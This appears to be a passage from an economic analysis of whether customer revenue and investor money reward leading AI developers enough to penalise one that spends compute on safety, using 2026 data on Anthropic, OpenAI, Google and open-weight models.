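The timing of Anthropic's revenue growth also fits the loop badly. According to You and Bye, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, while OpenAI led the index for the whole quarter. Anthropic took first place in June, and its revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Customers may respond late, or they may care more about programming than about the general ability that the index measures.

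OpenAI also did not earn more than Anthropic, despite having more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* concludes that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in compute in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole year. Taken literally, a comparison of the two companies' compute and revenue in 2026 would give a negative ε, meaning that more compute reduces revenue. More likely, the companies use their compute differently. OpenAI, for instance, serves many people who pay nothing.

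#### Prices and switching

Anthropic's customers can leave easily. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many contracts let them cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic has been trying to change this by offering discounts to businesses that sign fixed multi-year contracts. These would make ε smaller in the short run, because customers under contract can't respond immediately to a rival's better model.

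Customers also move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models at most six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*). A developer that stopped improving its models would probably lose most of its sales within a year. But these customers moved from one Anthropic model to another, which is much easier than changing suppliers, so the figure doesn't show how many would leave over a 31-day delay.

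Price competition has so far had a modest effect on revenue. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. A better model can also reduce a developer's revenue if it makes tasks cheaper and demand does not grow enough to compensate. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that each task costs customers 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, so they would have to run 67% more tasks to spend as much as before. However, a developer that failed to match the lower price might lose more revenue.

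The third-quarter slowdown is the closest thing to a test of how customers respond when a developer's models fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects it to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its competitors' in practical use. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calls the cause of the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

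The estimate of ε depends heavily on what caused the slowdown. If revenue had grown by 144% again, it would have been about two-thirds higher. Suppose Anthropic's models had slipped by as much as a 20% cut in compute would cause. If the slip explained the whole slowdown, ε would be about 2.3. If it explained a tenth, with the rest due to the season and the difficulty of growing so fast at that size, ε would be about 0.2. No published data separate these causes.

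### How much compute investors pay for

Investor money weakens the loop if it doesn't depend on who is ahead. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $2.5 billion and compute costs of about $4.4 billion, so customers could have paid for at most 58% of its compute. In the same months of 2026, revenue was $33.2 billion and compute cost $18.8 billion. Customers were then paying for all of Anthropic's compute, and Sacra reports that its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

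OpenAI still depends on investors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. OpenAI's revenue, at August's rate of slightly over $40 billion a year, would cover about four-fifths of that even if the company had no other costs.

Anthropic also has a large reserve to protect it from a fall in revenue. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It went public in November, in an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Under the preliminary terms in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was selling 97% of the shares and existing shareholders were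 selling the rest.

A reserve of this size could delay the loop for a while. If a careful developer of Anthropic's size earned 20% less than a rival with revenue of $68 billion a year (four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue), the shortfall would be about $14 billion a year, and $81 billion would cover it for about six years. But if the rival's revenue tripled each year, the same money would run out early in the third year.

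Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, far more than it has in reserve. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of this is due within the next 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. 吕 adds that about half of the total is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year after the first 12 months. Anthropic could still cancel some of these commitments, because about $214 billion of the total depends on conditions such as its partners securing financing. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports estimated compute payments of $150 billion to $175 billion on top of the total.

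Long commitments weaken the loop at first, because the chips arrive even if revenue falls short. Later they could strengthen it, because a developer that cannot meet its payments may have to give up capacity all at once. Friar says OpenAI commits capital in stages as demand appears, so its compute should follow its revenue more closely.

Investors also consider revenue. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion made sense only if the company earned $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. 吕 reports that after growth slowed in the third quarter, some investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion instead of $2 trillion. If a careful developer's lower revenue made investors equally cautious, their investment would strengthen the loop instead of weakening it.

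### Whether leads have grown

If ε were well above 1 and developers paid for compute mainly out of revenue, leaders should pull away from their rivals. But on Epoch AI's index, first place changed hands five times between March 2025 and June 2026. Google took the lead from OpenAI for 16 days in March 2025 and again for 23 days in November. OpenAI then led for six months, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overtook it in June. The lead was often smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Fable 5, for example, was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's best model, and each score could be off by about three points.

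The gap between the three companies hasn't grown steadily either. At the end of 2024, the leading company's best model was 8.4 points ahead of the third-place company's. The gap was 4.5 points in mid-2025, 5.1 at the end of that year and 7.9 in mid-2026. By then, Anthropic had gone from third to first, and Google had dropped to third. Google recovered within months. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and keeps its own index, reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google's model had taken first place on that index in late October. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first.

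These reversals make it unlikely that a strong loop has determined the developers' ranking so far. OpenAI lost its lead even though it had more compute than Anthropic and six times its revenue at the end of 2024. Even if customers reward better models as steeply as the estimate of 1.3 suggests, the extra revenue evidently was not enough to keep OpenAI ahead. Investors' money, better research decisions and a focus on programming could all have helped Anthropic catch up. Google can also pay for AI compute with advertising revenue, so it does not depend on AI revenue in the way the loop assumes.

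But these results are early, and a loop's effect takes time to appear. With an ε of 1.2 and a safety share of 20%, the careful developer would be about 112 days behind after two yearly rounds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, OpenAI had first reached the same score 109 days earlier. Seven months later, Anthropic was in front. Ordinary swings in the lead are therefore about as large as the effect of two years of a strong loop. The changes in first place also can't show the effect of a safety share, because nobody knows how much of its compute each company spent on safety.

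#### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer another test. Their developers give up some revenue because other companies can sell access to the same models. If revenue mattered most, these developers should be falling further behind. Each lag below is the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The first four lags are based on Epoch AI's scores. Raschka calculated the last from Artificial Analysis's scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

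| Open-weight model | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |

The lag grew during 2025 and shrank during 2026. It also grows between releases, so its size depends on the date of measurement. On the day before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the company's best model was nearly eight months behind.

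If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a three-month lag is equivalent to having 52% of the leader's effective compute, and a seven-month lag is equivalent to having about 21%. The improvement in 2026 suggests that a shortage of revenue has not yet forced these developers into a permanent decline. It does not show that ε is low, because developers of open models can also learn from the leaders' products and published research, and some, such as Alibaba and Amazon, have other businesses to pay for their chips. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind by Raschka's calculation, twice the lag of the best Chinese one.

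The lag is also longer for some abilities than for others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Customers who need that ability would have more reason to pay a leading developer than the general scores suggest, so ε may be higher in cybersecurity than in the market as a whole.
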